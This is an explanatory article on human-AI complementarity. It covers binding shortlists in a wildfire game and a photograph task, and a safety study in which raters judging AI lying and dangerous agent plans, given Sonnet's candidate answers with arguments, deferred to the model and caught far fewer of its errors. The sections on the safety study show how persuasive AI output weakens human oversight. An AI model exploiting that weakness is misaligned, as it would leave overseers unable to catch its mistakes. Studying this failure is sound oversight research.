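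The program's advice comes from a neural network that trained on 150,000 simulated games without any human players. For each burning tile, the network estimates the total future reward of putting out that tile now and playing as well as possible afterwards. The system turns these estimates into a binding list like this:

1. Rescale the estimates for the current turn so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
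2. Draw a small random number, typically about 0.01, and add it to the score of every tile except the best.
3. Show the best tile, and every other tile whose score is now within ε of the best. The player can't select the rest, which appear faded.

The number ε (epsilon) sets how much choice the player has. Suppose five tiles are burning, with scores of 1, 0.94, 0.87, 0.45 and 0, and the random number is 0.01:

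| ε | Scores of the tiles the player can choose |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1, 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 1, 0.94, 0.87 |
| 1 | all five |

At ε = 1 the player chooses without the network's help, and at ε = 0 the network in effect plays the game. At values in between, the length of the list varies from turn to turn. If the network rates one tile far above the others, the player has no choice on that turn.

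The researchers collected 400 games at each of about 40 values of ε. Players did best at values around 0.1, where their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of unaided players and 2.31% higher than that of the network playing alone.

Players' rewards are negative because the game subtracts a point for each tile that catches fire, so a 30% higher reward means roughly 30% fewer tiles lost. For every 100 tiles that unaided players lost, players with the system lost about 70 and the network alone lost about 72. The network alone therefore saved about 28 of the roughly 30 tiles, and the players' choices saved fewer than two more.

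That small advantage may be overstated. The researchers chose the best ε using the same games that they used to measure its benefit, and the best of 40 noisy averages will tend to look better than it really is. Their significance test (p = 0.01) doesn't account for this. The best ε was also bound to do at least about as well as either party alone, because the extreme values leave every choice to one or the other. However, several values of ε beat the network, which would be less likely if the advantage were due to chance.

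### How a weaker player can improve on a stronger AI

In the three-option example, a person who is much less accurate than the program can't achieve complementarity if the list always has two options. The wildfire players achieved it because the system gave them a choice only on turns when the network scored the top options almost equally.

Suppose that on 80 turns out of 100 the network rates one tile clearly highest, and that tile is right on 72 of them. On the other 20 turns it rates two tiles almost equally, and the slightly higher-rated one is right on 11. Alone, the network is right on 83 turns. A player who had to choose among all the burning tiles every time might be right on only 50. But if the player chooses between the two tiles on the 20 close turns and is right on 13, the player and network together are right on 85. The player only has to be more accurate than the network on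 the close turns.

In the hospital example, too, the doctor and the program did best when the doctor chose only for the patients who were hard for the program.

A player can do better than the network on close turns, even though both see the whole grid and have the same information. The network's estimates contain errors, and when two scores are almost equal, an error can easily put them in the wrong order. The player's errors come from a different source, such as misjudging how quickly a dense patch of trees will burn. Straitouri and colleagues say that researchers still need to understand what determines the size of the gain. The gain is also limited because two tiles with similar scores are often about equally good, and then it doesn't matter who chooses.

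The gain over unaided players is easier to understand, because removing the worst choices prevents mistakes that would otherwise build on each other. An unaided player can waste a turn on a tile that can't spread the fire because it has no healthy neighbours, and each mistake leaves a bigger fire for the next turn.

### Finding the right amount of choice

Collecting 400 games at each of 40 settings is an expensive way to find the best ε. Straitouri and colleagues propose a search that uses fewer games on bad settings:

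1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and have people play a few games at the midpoint of each.
2. Drop any interval whose average reward is so far below the best that it is unlikely to contain the best ε.
3. Split the remaining intervals in half and repeat, with more games per interval in each round.

This works only if similar values of ε give similar average rewards, and the small random number in the scores ensures this. Without the random number, a tiny change in ε could add a tile to the list on every turn of a certain kind, and the average reward could jump.

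The researchers tested the search on the rewards from their experiment. With the same number of games, it got closer to the best ε than a method that tries 100 evenly spaced values. They also prove a limit on how far the result falls short of the best ε, but the proof gives little assurance for this test. With the settings they used (4 games per interval in the first round, 16 in the second, and so on), their formula puts the chance that the guarantee fails above 100%. One run they describe in detail had a budget of 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people played in the experiment, so a search of this kind would still need many games in practice.

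### An optional list of candidate answers

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied people who check the work of AI systems. The 3,957 items included factual questions and tasks such as deciding whether an AI was lying, whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous, and which of two replies a person preferred. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on Prolific. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

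In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, each with a short argument for it. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from deferring to its first choice. Raters made the final decision and don't appear to have been limited to the list.

On its own, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items. The table compares raters with and without the list. The figures in the middle column are calculated from the others.

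| | All items | Items Sonnet got right | Items Sonnet got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Raters with the list | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |

The list barely changed the raters' overall accuracy, but it changed which items they got right. They agreed with Sonnet more often when it was right, but corrected far fewer of its mistakes. Someone who could always tell whether to believe Sonnet or the raters would be right on 78.0% of the items if the raters worked unaided, but on only about 72% if they had the list. This is a serious loss for anyone who wants people to catch an AI's errors.

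Raters and Sonnet made many of the same mistakes even without the list. Both were wrong on 22% of the items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been independent. With the list, both were wrong on 28%.

Surprisingly, shuffling the candidates didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on the questions about lying and 16% of the time on the questions about which reply a person preferred. Choosing at random among three candidates would do better. The raters didn't know which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they must have been drawn to it for another reason. The wrong answer may have been tempting for people and model alike. Sonnet may also have argued more convincingly for the answer it ranked first, and explanations can persuade people of wrong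 answers, as in the experiments of Bansal and colleagues.

The arguments matter especially for questions with only two possible answers, because a list that contains both doesn't narrow the options. Any effect has to come from what the model writes about them.

These numbers are tentative. Raters in the three conditions were different people, and it is unclear from the records whether the researchers assigned them at random. Some comparisons also rest on very few raters. For dangerous plans written out in detail, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the list, but only 11 people rated these plans unaided and 21 with the list. Sonnet could also search the web when the researchers measured its own accuracy on two sets of factual questions, but not when it drew up the candidates. On one of these sets, the list lowered raters' accuracy by 26.3 points, perhaps because they trusted candidates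 from a model that couldn't look anything up.

Shi and colleagues also describe two errors in their data that they caught before publishing. The first was that some items had about seven unaided raters but only three assisted ones. This made unaided raters look better than they were, because a larger group's majority vote is more accurate. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three raters is right 65% of the time and the majority of seven is right 71% of the time. The second was that, on one set of questions, the software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format, but almost none of the answers from raters who had another form of help.

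### Other kinds of help

In that other condition, Google's language model Gemini divided each question into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could edit everything. Accuracy was 64.5%, two points above raters alone and about one point above Gemini alone. But on items that Gemini got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, much as it had with the list. The method is meant to give people the difficult parts, but in one set of questions Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly checked its work.

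Shi and colleagues also used rules that chose between the person's answer and the model's after both had answered, based on how confident each was. They tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and raters. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, it did 0.3 points worse on average than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. The rules failed because confidence was a poor guide to which answer was right.

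These results fit the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI help did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) call this shortfall the synergy gap in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, which draws on that analysis and others. They argue that researchers concentrate too much on explanations, trust and interfaces.

People with a binding list only have to choose among the options left. They don't have to decide how far to believe the AI, as people do when they see one recommendation or three candidates with arguments. This may be why the binding lists did better, but the experiments differ in too many other ways, including their tasks and AI systems, to confirm it. Only the photograph experiment compared binding and optional lists on the same task.

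Another approach is to show people the evidence without the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which raters relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its verdict, and they call this a promising starting point. They also think it is worth testing the remedy for anchoring discussed earlier, which is to ask for the person's own judgment first.

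### The predictions about fixed lengths

Donahue and colleagues' central prediction is that two equally accurate parties do better together when one chooses a fixed number of options and the other picks from them. Neither the photograph study nor the wildfire game tests this, because in both the length of the list varied from case to case and the AI was clearly more accurate than the people.

The safety study comes closer to the model's conditions. It fixed the number of candidates at three and randomized their order, and the raters and Sonnet were almost equally accurate. With the list, the raters were slightly less accurate than either they or Sonnet were alone. This isn't evidence against the model, because the list wasn't binding and came with arguments, and the errors weren't independent. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* compares lists of varying and fixed length,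 but that comparison doesn't show whether a fixed-length list makes people more accurate than both parties are alone.

The published data from the photograph experiment could provide a proper test. Participants saw an average of 16 lists for each photograph, as many as there are possible lengths, so someone could take the two-label list for every photograph and compute how often people were right. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez report accuracy by length only for lists that contained the right label.

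If people are right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%, the Mallows model with 16 labels predicts a joint accuracy of 80.6% for a binding list of two. That is 4.6 points better than people alone and 4.2 points worse than the classifier alone. A result well above 84.8% would suggest that the model underestimates how differently people and classifiers err. A result below 76.0% would be a problem for the whole approach, because it would mean that people choose from short lists much worse than their unaided answers suggest.

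### Paid participants and convenient tasks

None of the participants in these three experiments took part as a professional in the field. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez say that studies with experts such as doctors would be important but expensive. Their own study cost £7,150 without experts, and the wildfire study cost £5,280.

It isn't clear whether experts would benefit more or less from a shortlist. A doctor may know things that the program doesn't, such as what a patient said in conversation. The doctor's errors would then be less like the program's, and combining the two would be more useful. But experts are more accurate, so a list has fewer of their errors to correct, and their accuracy falls more when a binding list leaves out the right answer.

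The researchers also chose tasks that leave room for improvement. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used a level of noise at which people sometimes fail. In De Toni and colleagues' simulations, conformal lists improved on people alone by 5.7 points at the lowest noise level and 25.7 points at the highest, so a different choice of noise could have produced a much smaller or larger effect. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a test model scored below 70%. They dropped several tasks because models were already nearly perfect at them, which left little for a person to add. One of these was finding hidden flaws in computer code, where the score was 95.8%.

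### Taking away the choice

A binding list can stop people from giving an answer they are sure of. A doctor who recognises a rare disease that the program has left out would have to choose a wrong diagnosis from the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reply that people already accept such limits, as when an aircraft's automatic systems prevent pilots from taking certain actions. But those systems rule out actions that are dangerous in themselves, while a shortlist can rule out the right action for the patient. Many people consider that kind of harm worse than a failure to help.

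The photograph and wildfire studies measured accuracy and rewards, but they also left out long-term effects, such as whether people resented the restriction or whether their skills declined. Turchi and colleagues argue that evaluations should cover such effects, and should check whether a system turns people into "rubber-stampers". When a wildfire player's list contains only one tile, the player has to click the tile the network picked. Someone who does that on most turns could lose the skill that makes it useful to give them a choice on the other turns.

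There are compromises between a binding list and an optional one. In the photograph study, people could choose from all the labels when the program found no good candidate and left the list empty. A hospital could also let doctors choose an option off the list if they write down a reason. That should reduce the errors doctors make by leaving the list on a whim, while keeping most of the cases where they leave it and are right. None of these experiments tested this rule.

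### Unfamiliar cases

A program can learn its cut-off from one group of cases and then be used on a different one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that this doesn't happen, and list this assumption among the limits of their work.

A binding list can make people much less accurate, because their accuracy with the list can't exceed its coverage. If people alone are right 76% of the time, a binding list must lower their accuracy on any group of cases where its coverage is below 76%. A program could have 95% coverage in the hospital where it was calibrated and 70% in another hospital with different patients. Nobody would notice from the lists, which would look just as plausible.

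Here an optional list has an advantage. With 70% coverage and 2 points lost to distraction, it does better than a binding list once people find the right answer in 5% of the cases where the program left it off. But to do that, people have to doubt the list, and the raters in the safety study doubted Sonnet too rarely. A hospital that uses binding lists could instead keep checking coverage on recent cases whose diagnosis has since become clear, and stop using the lists when coverage drops.
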